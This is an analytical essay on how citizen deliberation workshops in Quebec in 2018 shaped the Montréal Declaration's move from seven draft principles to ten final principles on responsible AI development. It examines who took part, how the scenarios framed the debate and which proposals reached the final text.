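# How citizen deliberation shaped the Montreal Declaration's ten principles and 2018 report

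## What were citizens given to work on, and how did the workshops run?

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). It has no legal force. The Université de Montréal unveiled it on 4 December 2018 in collaboration with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). (Mila is an AI research institute in Montreal.)

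The organisers began with a preliminary draft of seven principles, which they took to workshops of citizens, experts and stakeholders such as unions and companies. They called this process co-construction and wanted it to produce recommendations with strong democratic legitimacy. That legitimacy depends partly on who attended and partly on what the organisers gave them to discuss. The project team's most detailed account of the first workshops is an interim report (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), published in June 2018, about halfway through the process.

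### The forum and the seven-principle draft

The university presented the preliminary version at the close of the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, held at Montreal's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017. *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* (Travers, 2017) reports that about 400 people from AI, academia and government took part and discussed cybersecurity, legal liability, moral responsibility, cultural bias and jobs. The organisers wanted the forum to start a public discussion of AI's social effects, interest politicians and companies in it, and get different disciplines talking to each other.

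The draft had a short preamble, which treated intelligence as a tool with no value in itself, and then seven principles of one sentence each:

| Value | What the draft asked of AI development |
|---|---|
| Well-being | Aim ultimately at the well-being of all sentient beings |
| Autonomy | Foster the autonomy of all human beings, and keep that of computer systems under responsible control |
| Justice | Promote justice and try to eliminate discrimination, including by gender, age, ability, sexual orientation, ethnic or social origin, and religion |
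| Privacy | Offer guarantees of privacy, and give users access to their personal data and to the kinds of information an algorithm draws on |
| Knowledge | Promote critical thinking and protect people against propaganda and manipulation |
| Democracy | Encourage informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate |
| Responsibility | Have the people and organisations involved take responsibility by working against the risks |

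In the interim report, the organisers call the draft declaration schematic and say they deliberately kept its principles simple and consensual so that public deliberation could interpret and complete them. This simplicity left a lot undecided. The organisers give the example of Melody, a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses by phone. If Melody gets a diagnosis wrong and the patient's health collapses, the principle of responsibility does not settle whether to blame the developer, the company that profits or the body that certified the product.

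A nine-member scientific committee wrote the draft. Its members included the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, the law professor Vincent Gautrais and the public health professor Pascale Lehoux. The interim report does not list Christophe Abrassart, a design professor at the Université de Montréal, as a member. He later led the citizen deliberation while Dilhac led the committee that developed the Declaration, according to the credits of the final Montréal Declaration.

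The two jobs overlapped, though. Abrassart and Dilhac directed the interim report together. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* also lists Abrassart on the Declaration's scientific team and Dilhac on the working group for the deliberation. So Dilhac, a lead author of the draft, also helped run the process that tested it and write up the results.

### From a scenario to a newspaper front page

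Dilhac later gave a Canadian parliamentary committee three reasons for consulting more than experts, in testimony available on openparliament.ca. He said that AI concerns everyone, so everyone should have a chance to speak about it. Its dilemmas also involve many values at once, and experts alone cannot decide among them in a diverse society. Finally, he said the public will not trust AI if it has no part in the conversation. The organisers wanted reasoned proposals, which an opinion poll asking whether people would prefer a human surgeon to a robot would not produce.

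Most sessions took one of two forms. Citizen cafés lasted about three hours, took place in public libraries and were open to anybody. Two full-day sessions, in March 2018 at the Société des arts technologiques in Montreal and in April at the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City, brought together citizens, experts and stakeholders. In both forms, people worked in small groups at tables. The interim report's timetable for the cafés lists six to ten people at each table with a facilitator, while the Université de Montréal gives the number as five to eight. The organisers borrowed from the "world café" format, in which people normally move from table to table, but kept each person at the same table so that the discussion could go deeper.

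Each participant received a booklet with the seven principles, a glossary and examples of measures a group might recommend. Each table also received a scenario, a short story set in Quebec in 2025. The organisers prepared 18 scenarios, on health, the smart city, education, work, and policing and the courts. In one, Olivier learns that one of his 126 "digital twins", people whose biology and health profiles match his own, has just been diagnosed with depression. An algorithm at Health Canada advises him to get preventive treatment and to work less than 40 hours a week. He ignores the advice because he has an important contract to finish, and over the following months 25 of his twins receive a similar diagnosis. In another, a judge has to sentence a woman who hacked her ex-partner's smart refrigerator. An algorithm gives the woman an 80% chance of reoffending, but it has no data on a new rehabilitation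 programme that the judge would like to try.

A table then went through three steps:

1. Participants named the ethical issues that the scenario raised for 2025. They wrote them individually on sticky notes, discussed them together, and picked two or three priorities, often by voting with coloured dots.
2. They worked backwards from 2025 to measures that Quebec could introduce in 2018-2020, such as a law, a training course, a new public body or a certification scheme.
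3. They wrote the headline and opening paragraph of a newspaper front page from 2020, reporting the launch of one of their measures.

The front page was meant to make groups think about who would carry out a proposal and how long that would take. Time was short, especially at the library cafés, where the timetable allowed one hour for the ethical issues and about another hour for everything else at the table. On the full days, participants had an hour and a half for issues in the morning and an hour and a quarter for recommendations after lunch, each followed by a plenary discussion.

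The organisers used the term "orphan issue" for anything that none of the seven principles covered. A group that found one could propose an addition to the Declaration.

One library table of eight people discussed a scenario in which driverless cars run at 50 km/h in lanes behind safety barriers. Cyclists protest against the loss of street space by throwing themselves in front of the cars, whose "altruistic" settings protect people outside the vehicle. The participants sorted their notes under the principles. Under privacy, someone asked whether everybody's journeys could be traced, and under democracy and justice, someone asked whether only the better-off would enjoy smooth traffic. A question about hacking whole fleets of cars didn't clearly fit any of the principles, so the participants proposed security as a new one, and after about 45 minutes of discussion it was among their three priorities.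 On their front page, dated 13 March 2020, they announced that Quebec's public libraries were teaching people how to live with autonomous vehicles. The organisers chose this table as an illustration, and others may not have gone as well.

Outside the workshops, a little over 80 people answered an online questionnaire, whose 35 questions followed the seven values, and the organisers received 15 written submissions. Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, also ran two-hour cafés outside the libraries, with very short scenarios and more open discussion.

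### Who sat at the tables

The organisers expected sceptics to object that the public is too ignorant to deal with such questions, or too easily led by demagogues. They answered with four conditions under which non-experts can deliberate well. Groups should be diverse in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin, so that each person brings a different perspective. Participants need relevant and reliable information before they start. The discussion needs moderation, since people favour opinions that confirm their own and groups tend to drift towards extremes. Finally, this kind of deliberation works only in small groups, so the organisers should repeat the exercise many times.

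The workshops met the first condition least well. Universities, research centres and their networks brought in many people who already developed or used AI. To reach the general public, the organisers relied on partners' websites and social media, and above all on each library's efforts. They describe no random draw or quotas. Men and women came in nearly equal numbers, but the organisers report that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were aged 19 to 34. They chart participants by sex, age, schooling and sector of work, but not by ethnic origin, although the condition includes it.

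Some of the skew came from the venues. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists fourteen workshops and cafés between February and April 2018. The first was at a winter school with about thirty students, and two others were held in an undergraduate course on ethics and internal security. On the full days, by contrast, one table on work, described in detail in the interim report, had nearly ten researchers and other experts and one woman who was there as a citizen. She had already been to a library workshop.

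The headcount is also uncertain. The organisers claim more than 500 participants, but their chart by sex covers fewer than half that number, 227 people (122 and 105). The results in the interim report come from 45 tables, which would have seated 225 to 360 people at five to eight per table, or 270 to 450 at six to ten. The claim of more than 500 could still be right, because some sessions may fall outside the 45 tables and not everyone will have filled in a form. But the interim report gives that figure for about fifteen workshops from February to April, while Dilhac's testimony to parliament gives it for more than 20 events over eight months. It is safest to conclude that several hundred people took part and that the published profile describes only some of them.

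A session at the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montreal, suggests that who took part affected which issues came up. Secondary-school students and retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood discussed a smart refrigerator that nudges a family towards healthier food. They talked about cooking as a relationship between people, with its own social skills and a "touch of love". The organisers note that this had not come up in other consultations that used the same scenario. This is only one session, but it is consistent with the idea that a broader mix of participants would have raised other issues elsewhere.

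The organisers kept more of their promises on information and moderation. Cafés opened with half an hour on AI and its ethics, and full-day sessions with about an hour. Facilitators ran the tables, and the organisers also planned to add unexpected events to the scenarios to unsettle groups that were converging on one view. The ethicists' job was to tell participants when an argument was mistaken or biased, and why, which gave them some influence over which arguments the groups kept. The organisers conceded that experts can also be biased and overconfident, and had them join the workshops as citizens partly to weaken their authority.

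The argument for repetition goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group has a better than even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they all judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. If each has a 60% chance, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, so adding ill-informed people makes the group less reliable. The organisers acknowledge that discussion destroys independence. They accepted that loss because good discussion should make each person more competent, and they used many small groups to make up for the lack of a large one.

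Condorcet's result fits the workshops only loosely. It applies to questions with a correct answer, but the organisers hold that public ethics means favouring some legitimate interests over others. The tables were also not fully independent, since they worked from the same principles and heard much the same introduction. There was not much repetition either, as 45 tables shared 18 scenarios, an average of two and a half tables per scenario.

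### The objection that the draft framed the debate

A small group of academics had chosen seven values before any workshop took place. In a written submission, Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine warned that the Declaration could become a technocratic exercise instead of a truly democratic one. Other people asked the organisers who was writing the Declaration, and whether drawing up principles to guide AI amounted to endorsing it.

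Parts of the interim report support the worry. The organisers write that the earlier phase had settled the "what", or which principles belong in a declaration, and that the workshops would now look at how controversies might arise and what to do about them. Their diagram of the process starts with seven principles in November 2017 and ends with a "validated" declaration in late 2018. This is hard to reconcile with their promise, in the same report, that experts would not hand citizens a framework merely to validate. The organisers also attached values to the scenarios. Their outline of five of them lists privacy as the sample issue for the digital twins and fair sharing of public space, under justice, for the driverless cars. Even the introductory talk ended with the question of how society should organise itself to make ethical use of intelligent machines, which assumes that society will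 use them.

The organisers replied that the draft, though incomplete, supplied a "basic moral vocabulary" for starting the discussion, and that the Declaration would stay open to revision. This reply has some merit, since strangers with an hour to talk need a starting point, and a list of familiar values constrains them less than a finished code would have. To those who saw the whole project as an endorsement of the technology, the organisers answered that criticism alone would neither stop it nor change its course. Participants sometimes went beyond what they were given. The library table added security, and some people elsewhere proposed a moratorium.

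The orphan-issue rule only partly answers the objection. To use it, a group had to notice that its concern fitted none of the seven headings, and words as broad as "justice" and "responsibility" can cover almost anything. A group could easily file a new concern under an existing heading. The concern would then reach the drafters as a new principle only if someone reading the notes later saw that it deserved one.

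## What did participants say was missing or most important?

By June 2018 the research team had analysed results from 45 tables: 12 on health, 11 on the smart city and connected objects, 9 on education, 8 on policing and the courts, and 5 on work. More tables set priorities related to responsibility than to any other principle in the draft. Participants also raised concerns the draft barely covered or left out, and from these the team drew five candidate principles for possible addition to the Declaration. The worry that AI would weaken relationships between people came up in every sector but did not become a candidate principle.

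### What the tables put first

The team matched each table's two or three priority issues to the seven principles and counted the tables for each principle. In the interim report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable gives these figures:

| Principle | Education | Policing and courts | Health | Work | Smart city | All tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 29 |
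| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 26 |
| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Number of tables | 9 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 45 |

The five sector figures for justice add up to 23, not 21, so there is a small error somewhere in that row.

The totals add up to 161, but 45 tables with at most three issues each could have chosen no more than 135, so the team must have filed many issues under several principles. For example, the table of researchers and experts on work said that people treat technological change as inevitable and urgent instead of taking the time for an informed public debate. The team filed this issue under democracy, knowledge and collective autonomy. Together, the table's three issues covered all seven principles except privacy.

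The 29 for responsibility means that 29 tables had at least one priority that the team connected with it. The figure doesn't measure how many people cared about responsibility, or how much. The team counted only what each table had agreed on, so the figure doesn't show disagreement within a table. It also leaves out issues that tables discussed but did not prioritise, which the organisers warn may be just as important. They call the whole analysis preliminary and don't explain how they assigned issues to principles.

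The ranking also depends on how many tables each sector had. Health had the most, with 12, of which ten prioritised responsibility and nine prioritised privacy. If each sector counted equally, justice would move up to second, prioritised by an average of 57% of tables, behind responsibility (64%) and just ahead of autonomy (56%). Responsibility comes first and democracy last either way, but I wouldn't put much weight on the order in between.

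The scenarios probably influenced the results too. For the scenario about a company that replaces workers with robots, the organisers' sample issue was the fair sharing of productivity gains, under justice, and all five work tables prioritised justice. Participants did not always follow the organisers' lead, though. The sample issue for driverless cars was also a matter of justice, yet only four of the 11 smart-city tables prioritised justice, while nine prioritised autonomy. (Some of those tables had other scenarios.)

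Participants wanted a human to answer for each court decision, and they wanted to be able to trace errors, which is hard if nobody can tell what an algorithm took into account. Some cared more about prevention than blame. One participant preferred binding rules that stop things going wrong to knowing whom to sue afterwards. Participants used "autonomy" to mean the freedom to go against an AI system's advice and the freedom to refuse such systems altogether without being shut out of society. The draft's single sentence on autonomy did not mention a right to refuse.

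Participants at the health tables raised privacy worries about hacking, private companies' access to medical data, and the reuse of data for a different purpose. Some participants wanted patients to own their data outright. At the education tables, discussion of knowledge was largely about what would become of teachers' expertise, whereas the draft had covered critical thinking and propaganda. Participants at the smart-city tables connected democracy with access to public space, and doubted that public authorities were really independent of the technology's development.

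Participants raised concerns about company power under several of these headings. The organisers report that a large majority wanted to reconcile private interests with public ones and prevent monopolies, and participants at some tables proposed nationalising AI. Answers to the online questionnaire were more divided. Most respondents who addressed the point feared that profit would steer AI away from the common good, but others saw private companies as the best protection against political agendas.

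### How one table arrived at security

The eight people at the library table on driverless cars were interested in new technology, and they also cycled and walked with their families. The full version of their scenario ends in a crash. Robin, an IT specialist, has switched his partner Samia's car from "altruistic" to "selfish" without her knowledge, so that it protects her first. A protesting cyclist jumps in front of the car, expecting it to spare her, and is badly hurt. Technicians at the traffic control centre have also failed to slow the car.

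One participant wrote a note asking who was responsible for the accident in the story, but most of the notes that the organisers quote are about daily life in the city. Participants asked whether people would become too dependent on the cars, whether there would be less room for spontaneity, whether poorer districts would get different roads from richer ones, and whether data on people's journeys would start to shape how the city was planned. The discussion then moved to whether a central body should manage personal data, and whether someone could tamper with the algorithms.

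Three groups of issues came out on top in the vote:

- **Security:** a centralised system would be easy to hack. The group saw a dilemma between smooth traffic for everyone and the vulnerability of the system that provides it.
- **Justice:** some people might be excluded, with the cars' settings varying by social class and "VIP" settings for a few.
- **Well-being and autonomy:** people might lose spontaneous journeys and freedom of movement, and the system would track where they were.

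Responsibility, the most common priority across the 45 tables, was not on this list. The organisers found the selection original because debates about driverless cars usually focus on security, responsibility and privacy. They contrasted it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Moral Machine, a website that approaches the subject using the trolley problem, a dilemma about whom to save when someone will die either way.

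I think the organisers are right about justice and autonomy. Nothing in the scenario suggests that rich and poor would get different settings. Security is less clearly the group's own idea, since the plot depends on a man who alters a car's software. The participants still had to think beyond one altered car to an attack on a whole fleet, and to notice that the draft had no principle for it.

This table also shows how the counts can hide what was missing. The team's chart has rows only for the original seven principles, so it omits security. The group's worry about location tracking sounds like a privacy issue, but it appears under well-being and autonomy.

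The group wrote its front page about a "first workshop on autonomous mobility literacy". The libraries' course would include test rides, lessons on sharing the street and on the algorithms' settings, and advice on joining a city committee that made decisions about the cars. The group had come to treat hacking partly as a problem of training people to be vigilant together. At another library, a group with a driverless-car scenario asked how a city could run an intelligent transport system democratically, so similar scenarios could lead groups to different principles.

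### Five candidates for new principles

To find possible new principles, the team searched all the discussions, including issues that no table had prioritised, for concerns that cut across sectors and existing principles. The five candidates are the researchers' interpretation of those discussions, illustrated with quotations. The interim report doesn't give the number of tables that raised each one.

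**Environment.** Participants asked how to make sure that AI uses natural and material resources responsibly and fairly, and whether its energy balance could be positive. One complained that people forget the energy and space needed to store ever more data. The draft did not mention the environment, apart from a general reference to the well-being of all sentient beings. In the organisers' summaries, the scenarios include a score based on a family's carbon footprint and a green logistics company, but nothing about AI's own consumption. Of the five candidates, this one seems the least likely to have come from the organisers.

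**Diversity and equity.** The team found that participants used "justice" for two things, and suggested splitting the principle. A diversity principle would aim for mechanisms free of discriminatory bias, though the draft's justice principle already opposed discrimination on nearly the same grounds. Participants added an objection to sorting people into a few standard profiles, even if the sorting is unbiased. One said that losing diversity leads to extreme standardisation, and participants at the education tables wanted schools to keep room for different kinds of intelligence.

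An equity principle would require that everyone can share in AI's benefits and that AI reduces economic and social inequality. One participant asked whether only the richest would have access to new technologies. At the work tables, people wanted productivity gains divided fairly between social groups, and between cities and the regions. A hiring algorithm could treat every applicant without bias and still fail to meet this principle if the company's owners kept all the savings.

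**Prudence.** The team combined trust, reliability and security in this principle. Participants doubted that the data behind AI systems were representative and that people would interpret the results correctly. One warned that because an algorithm seems scientific, a person may forget that it can be wrong. The team then added hacking, cyberattacks and misuse, and described a dilemma between "collective fluidity" and "system vulnerability", which are almost the exact words on the driverless-car table's poster. That table's contribution can therefore be traced into a candidate principle, although the table had proposed security as a separate principle.

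**Transparency.** Participants wanted to understand an algorithm's decisions and be able to do something about them. The draft's privacy principle already offered people access to the kinds of information an algorithm uses, but that wouldn't explain why someone was turned down for a job. Participants at a library table on AI in recruitment asked for openness about variables, data and parameters, and for an explanation of each decision in ordinary language. According to the team, people could then check a decision, work out who was responsible for it and correct discriminatory bias. Explanations might also help those who felt unfairly refused a job, social assistance or insurance.

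Participants warned twice that transparency could make systems easier to hack. Publishing the code of a system that detects fraud, for instance, could help a fraudster as well as an honest applicant. The team noted the warning but did not say how to weigh transparency against security. One participant raised a more basic difficulty, asking who checks what is going on behind the curtain if AI analyses things too complex for the human mind. Transparency is the only one of the five candidates without its own principle in the final list that Dilhac gave in his testimony on openparliament.ca.

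### Human contact and the final decision

The team reported participants' worries about the relationship between humans and AI separately from the five candidates. In health, people feared losing the bond between doctor and patient, and objected that a person is more than biological data. In education, one participant thought that too much AI equipment in schools would make teachers useless. At the tables discussing the courts, participants said that AI systems might lack empathy, instinct and wisdom. They also criticised algorithms for giving a static picture of people, who can change. This criticism fits the sentencing scenario, which included an untried rehabilitation programme.

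Some of these wishes conflict. Participants wanted medical AI to consider the whole person, which would require many more kinds of data, but they also wanted strict limits on the use of personal data. The organisers acknowledge that the workshops did not resolve this dilemma.

Most of these examples are about professional services, but participants who discussed cooking at the Maison d'Haïti had the same worry about the home, where no doctor or teacher is involved. They thought a smart refrigerator could make cooking less authentic even if it improved a family's diet. A principle about health or free choice would not capture this concern very well, because the family might be healthier and might have chosen the refrigerator freely.

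The concern about human contact also appears in other studies. In *Community perspectives on health AI*, participants feared a loss of personal connection in care and wanted AI to assist health workers without replacing them. In *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health*, a panel of citizens and experts named the dehumanisation of health care as a risk. These findings make it less likely that the Montreal scenarios alone produced the concern.

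Participants who raised human contact often went on to raise human control. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Les délibérations en un coup d’œil* (2018), the organisers' short summary, reports that a majority wanted AI to remain a tool and a human to make the final decision. It uses the word "consensus" only for a vaguer demand, that humans keep a central place in an increasingly artificial world. The interim report applies the rule about final decisions to court rulings, hiring and medical diagnoses, and quotes a participant as saying, "AI proposes, the human disposes." Outside the workshops, respondents to the online questionnaire repeatedly described AI as an aid to decisions, and Jean-Claude Ravet, editor of the magazine *Relations*, warned in a written submission against using technology to escape human responsibility.

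Participants meant different things by a human decision, however. A group discussing preventive arrest said that AI must have no right to judge human behaviour and that a human must always take part in the final decision. A group discussing parole asked for a right to appeal to a human judge, which would still let a computer decide first. The difference matters because many people never appeal, and the organisers expected managers to push for automated decisions to save money.

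## How did seven principles become ten?

The preliminary version had seven principles, each one sentence long. The final Montréal Declaration has ten, each with an opening sentence and four to ten numbered articles. Knowledge no longer has its own heading, justice became two principles (equity and diversity inclusion), and prudence, solidarity and sustainable development are new.

Most of these changes match the five candidate principles that the organisers drew from the workshops in June 2018. Four became principles, with the environment renamed sustainable development, and the fifth, transparency, became part of the principle on democracy. Solidarity was not one of the five, and its origin is unclear.

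### The two texts compared

The last column of the table uses three labels. "Documented" means the organisers reported the idea in June, either as a candidate principle or as something most participants wanted, and it then appeared in the final text. "Resemblance" means participants discussed something similar, but no known record connects it to the change. "None known" means the change has no known source in the workshops. The June report predates the final drafting, so even a documented link can't show why the drafters accepted an idea.

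| Final principle | Starting point in the draft | Main change | Link to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being | Adds health, working conditions, stress and anxiety | Resemblance |
| Respect for autonomy | Autonomy, knowledge | Takes in critical thinking and propaganda, and adds digital literacy | Resemblance |
| Protection of privacy and intimacy | Privacy | Turns access to personal data into extensive control over it, and protects thoughts and emotions | Resemblance |
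| Solidarity | No principle | Protects human relationships and encourages the sharing of risks | Resemblance for most articles |
| Democratic participation | Democracy, part of privacy | Requires transparency and public control of AI | Documented for transparency |
| Equity | Justice | Adds the sharing of AI's benefits, and keeps the ban on discrimination | Documented for shared benefits |
| Diversity inclusion | Justice | Opposes the standardisation of people | Documented |
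| Prudence | Part of responsibility | Requires foresight, testing and limits on misuse | Documented for reliability and security |
| Responsibility | Responsibility | Keeps humans answerable for decisions | Documented for the final human decision; none known for the limit on blame |
| Sustainable development | No principle | Covers energy, waste and ecosystems | Documented for energy and resources |

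Every sentence in the draft used "should", whereas all ten opening sentences in the final text use "must". The articles use both words, and one says that people "should" know when an artificial intelligence system (AIS, the Declaration's term) has made a decision about them. A workshop participant had wanted binding rules, but there is no sign that this request led to the new wording. The change to "must" did not make the principles binding, because the Declaration has no legal force.

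The articles probably matter more. A company could agree with the draft's sentence on justice without changing anything it did, but it would find it harder to agree that public authorities must always have access to its code, which is now an article under democratic participation. Dilhac said in his testimony on openparliament.ca that there were 60 articles. The Declaration's web page lists 62, but one of the autonomy articles appears twice, so 61 are distinct.

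The drafters also rewrote the preamble. The draft's preamble had raised the possibility of "ethical machines" that make decisions according to moral principles. The new one omits them and warns against reducing society to numbers and ruling it through algorithms. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable reports that several participants had criticised the belief that technology can organise society rationally. The organisers made a similar argument in the introduction to the same report, so the warning could have come from either group.

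### Changes that began as candidate principles

At a Quebec City discussion table on work, participants asked for algorithms that would favour "diversity, inclusion and social justice". The organisers suggested treating diversity and equity as two principles, and the drafters did so. The equity principle requires AI to bring social and economic benefits to everyone by reducing inequalities, which is close to the wording of the candidate principle.

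Under the diversity inclusion principle, AIS must not lock people into a user profile or fix their identity, especially in "education, justice, or business". Participants had raised versions of this worry about schools and courts, and at a table on work they asked how to avoid freezing people into categories. This article is one of the easiest to connect with what participants said.

The drafters also changed the candidates. The organisers had put the ban on discrimination under diversity, but it became the first article under equity. The list of grounds also became shorter. The final article drops age and mental and physical abilities, which both the draft and the June candidate had named, and lists social, sexual, ethnic, cultural and religious differences, "among other things". An older worker whom a hiring algorithm rejects because of her age can now rely only on those last three words.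 No participant is known to have asked for this change.

Some of the other articles under these two principles are milder versions of what participants wanted. Most participants wanted to prevent monopolies, by coercive legal measures if necessary. Under the final article, each type of service need only have enough variety to prevent "de facto monopolies". At one table on work, participants asked what would be fair when a company turns its employees' unwritten know-how into data for robots. A related article treats the digital activity of people who use online services as labour that creates value, but it does not cover employees. An article on working conditions from mining to recycling has no known source in the workshops.

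The sustainable development principle clearly began with participants' concern about energy and natural resources. Its first article requires data centres to aim for the greatest possible energy efficiency, which addresses one participant's complaint about data storage. The articles on electronic waste, repair and biodiversity go beyond those concerns. The organisers mentioned electronic waste in June, when they chose the environment as a theme for the autumn workshops. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction workshop in Paris* reports that participants later discussed the environment at the Canadian embassy's cultural centre in Paris. That short notice gives the topics but not what anybody proposed, so the later workshops are a possible but unconfirmed source for these additional articles.

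Prudence changed more between the June candidate and the final version. The candidate was mainly about whether people could trust AI systems to be reliable and secure. The final principle begins by requiring everyone involved in developing AI to anticipate harm. This is closer to the draft's principle of responsibility, under which developers and others were to work against the risks. The participants' concern with reliability and security remains in an article requiring strict tests before a system goes on the market. That article also covers the security principle proposed by the library table. No article under prudence covers the warning about people trusting algorithms too much.

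Another article under prudence deals with dual use, meaning research that can serve both good and harmful purposes. The organisers had already put dual use on their autumn agenda, so participants in the later workshops probably did not introduce the idea, though they may have developed it.

Transparency did not become a principle of its own, but some of the Declaration's most specific articles cover it. Under the Declaration, people affected by a decision should be able to get a justification in language they understand, including the main "factors and parameters" behind it. Participants at the library table on recruitment had asked for almost exactly this.

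Participants at several tables on the courts wanted the code of AI used there to be open, and some wanted this for the whole public sector. Others had warned that openness would help hackers, and the organisers left the conflict unresolved in June. The drafters resolved it by requiring the code of decision-making algorithms used by public authorities to be open to all, unless misuse would create a high risk of serious danger. The organisers had also reported a need to make algorithms intelligible to everyone, but the drafters required only that AIS that make important decisions be intelligible "to their creators".

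Moving transparency also changed the purpose of the democracy principle. In the draft, AI was supposed to encourage democratic debate, whereas in the final text AI is itself subject to democratic debate and control. Citizens should also have the opportunity and skills to deliberate on the "social parameters" of public systems, which resembles the library table's plan to teach residents about the settings of driverless cars and help them join a city committee. The final principle no longer mentions cooperation.

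### Familiar principles with new content

The knowledge principle became part of the autonomy principle. One article now calls for digital and media literacy and critical thinking, and another opposes lies and propaganda. The merger makes some sense, because people who can't judge information will find it hard to make free choices. The organisers had already connected the two subjects in June, when they asked how to protect citizens' "critical autonomy" against political misuse of AI. Participants often asked for training in digital literacy, but they are not known to have asked for the merger. When participants at the education tables discussed knowledge, they had largely talked about teachers' expertise, which no article under autonomy covers.

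The Declaration only partly protects the freedom to avoid AI systems without being shut out of society, which participants had also linked to autonomy. Its privacy principle gives people a right to disconnect in their private lives and bars companies from making access to a service conditional on giving up control of personal data. Neither article guarantees that someone who refuses an AI doctor or a hiring algorithm can deal with a human instead.

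The article on access to services resembles a proposal from the smart-city tables. Participants there suggested that the owner of a smart refrigerator should own the data it produces and be able to refuse to share them with the manufacturer or an insurer "without penalty". Some of the health tables' concerns also appear in the final text, which gives people extensive control over their data and the freedom to donate them to research. Participants who discussed predictive arrests at another library asked for rights to correct data and have them forgotten, but the privacy articles include neither right.

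Experts may have had a large part in the eight privacy articles. Sébastien Gambs, a computer scientist who specialises in privacy, was not on the committee that wrote the draft, but he spoke about its privacy principle at a university event in February 2018, and the final Montréal Declaration's credits list him on the scientific team. This doesn't prove that he wrote any particular article. The Montreal AI Ethics Meetup, a group of AI researchers and citizens, also examined the principles outside the workshops, holding several two-hour sessions and sending the organisers a detailed report.

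Responsibility changed the most among the principles that kept their names. Its new opening sentence says that AI must not lessen human responsibility when decisions are made. The article that follows most closely from the workshops says that a human must make the final decision, freely and with adequate information, wherever a decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation. A majority of participants had wanted this. The organisers had already described the "last decision" as a problem dating back to the algorithms of the 1950s, but the draft did not include it.

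The drafters limited the rule to cases "where time and circumstance permit". This makes it looser than the rule proposed by the group on preventive arrest, which wanted a human in every final decision. It is still stricter than a Quebec City group's proposal on parole, which guaranteed a human judge only on appeal. The condition could be sensible for an automatic braking system, which must act before a person could decide, but a court or an employer with a large backlog might also claim that time did not permit a human decision.

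The last article under responsibility says it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used an AIS if it was proven reliable and they used it as intended. This partly answers the question about Melody, the chatbot that gives a patient a wrong diagnosis. If Melody had passed proper tests, the patient could not reasonably blame its developer, and it isn't clear whether she could blame anybody else. A different group in Montreal, which discussed parole, had asked for accountability for the algorithm's creation, data and consequences. Nothing known from the workshops explains why the drafters limited blame in this way.

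### Where did solidarity come from?

The principle of solidarity says that AI must be compatible with maintaining bonds "among people and generations". It has six articles, and their links to the workshops vary:

| What the article covers | Closest known discussion in the workshops |
|---|---|
| Fulfilling moral and emotional relationships, and less vulnerability and isolation | Participants in every sector feared losing the human and emotional quality of relationships |
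| AI that collaborates with people and encourages people to work together | Participants wanted humans and AI to complement each other |
| No replacement of people in duties that require good human relationships | Participants feared that teachers would become useless |
| A patient's relationships with family and health care staff | Participants feared losing the bond between doctor and patient |
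| No encouragement of cruelty towards robots that resemble humans or animals | None known |
| A fairer sharing of individual and collective risks | One table on work proposed an insurance fund to help people retrain and adapt |

The first four are close to what participants said. In June the organisers had summed up much of the discussion of well-being as a call for "a human and emotional relationship of quality" between professionals and the people they serve. The final articles on well-being don't mention relationships. The drafters seem to have moved this concern from well-being into a separate principle. The article on collaboration may also come partly from the word "cooperation", which they removed from the democracy principle.

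The article on robots is harder to trace to the citizen deliberations. Some participants at the smart-city tables had the opposite worry, that society might lower the status of humans and give more importance to protecting objects.

The concern for relationships may also have come partly from the organisers, who used Melody as an example in their introductory talks. In their analysis of this example, the organisers ask what a relationship between patient and doctor means when the doctor is a chatbot, and what people would lose. Participants still applied the question to teaching, courts and cooking, so they did more than repeat the talk.

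None of this explains who suggested the word "solidarity", or when. It was not among the June candidates, the themes the organisers announced for the autumn, or the three policy priorities they had settled on by then. The drafters must have made it a principle between June and December 2018. Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that it "is not found in other documents", but did not say who had proposed it.

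His claim is also too strong. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, listed "justice, equity, and solidarity" together as one of its principles for AI. The Montreal organisers knew the group's document, because they repeat its warning about "ethics shopping" in the interim report. The word could have come from that document, from a participant in the autumn or from the drafters themselves. The answer is most likely to be in the part of the December 2018 report on the autumn activities.

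### What the two leaders have said about the redrafting

Dilhac told parliament that the Declaration was "the result of that participatory process". He explained why the organisers had consulted the public and how the principles work together, but did not link any principle or article to a particular workshop. He added that industry should stop trying to write ethical principles in place of citizens and experts.

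Official descriptions of the process differ in how much credit they give participants. The Spanish edition (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2023) calls the principles and recommendations a joint construction. At the launch, Mila described the text as the product of more than a year of "work, research and consultations". The Declaration's credits describe it as the work of a scientific team that "draws on" the consultation and on dialogue with experts and stakeholders. The description in the credits fits the evidence best because it separates the people who wrote the text from those who contributed ideas.

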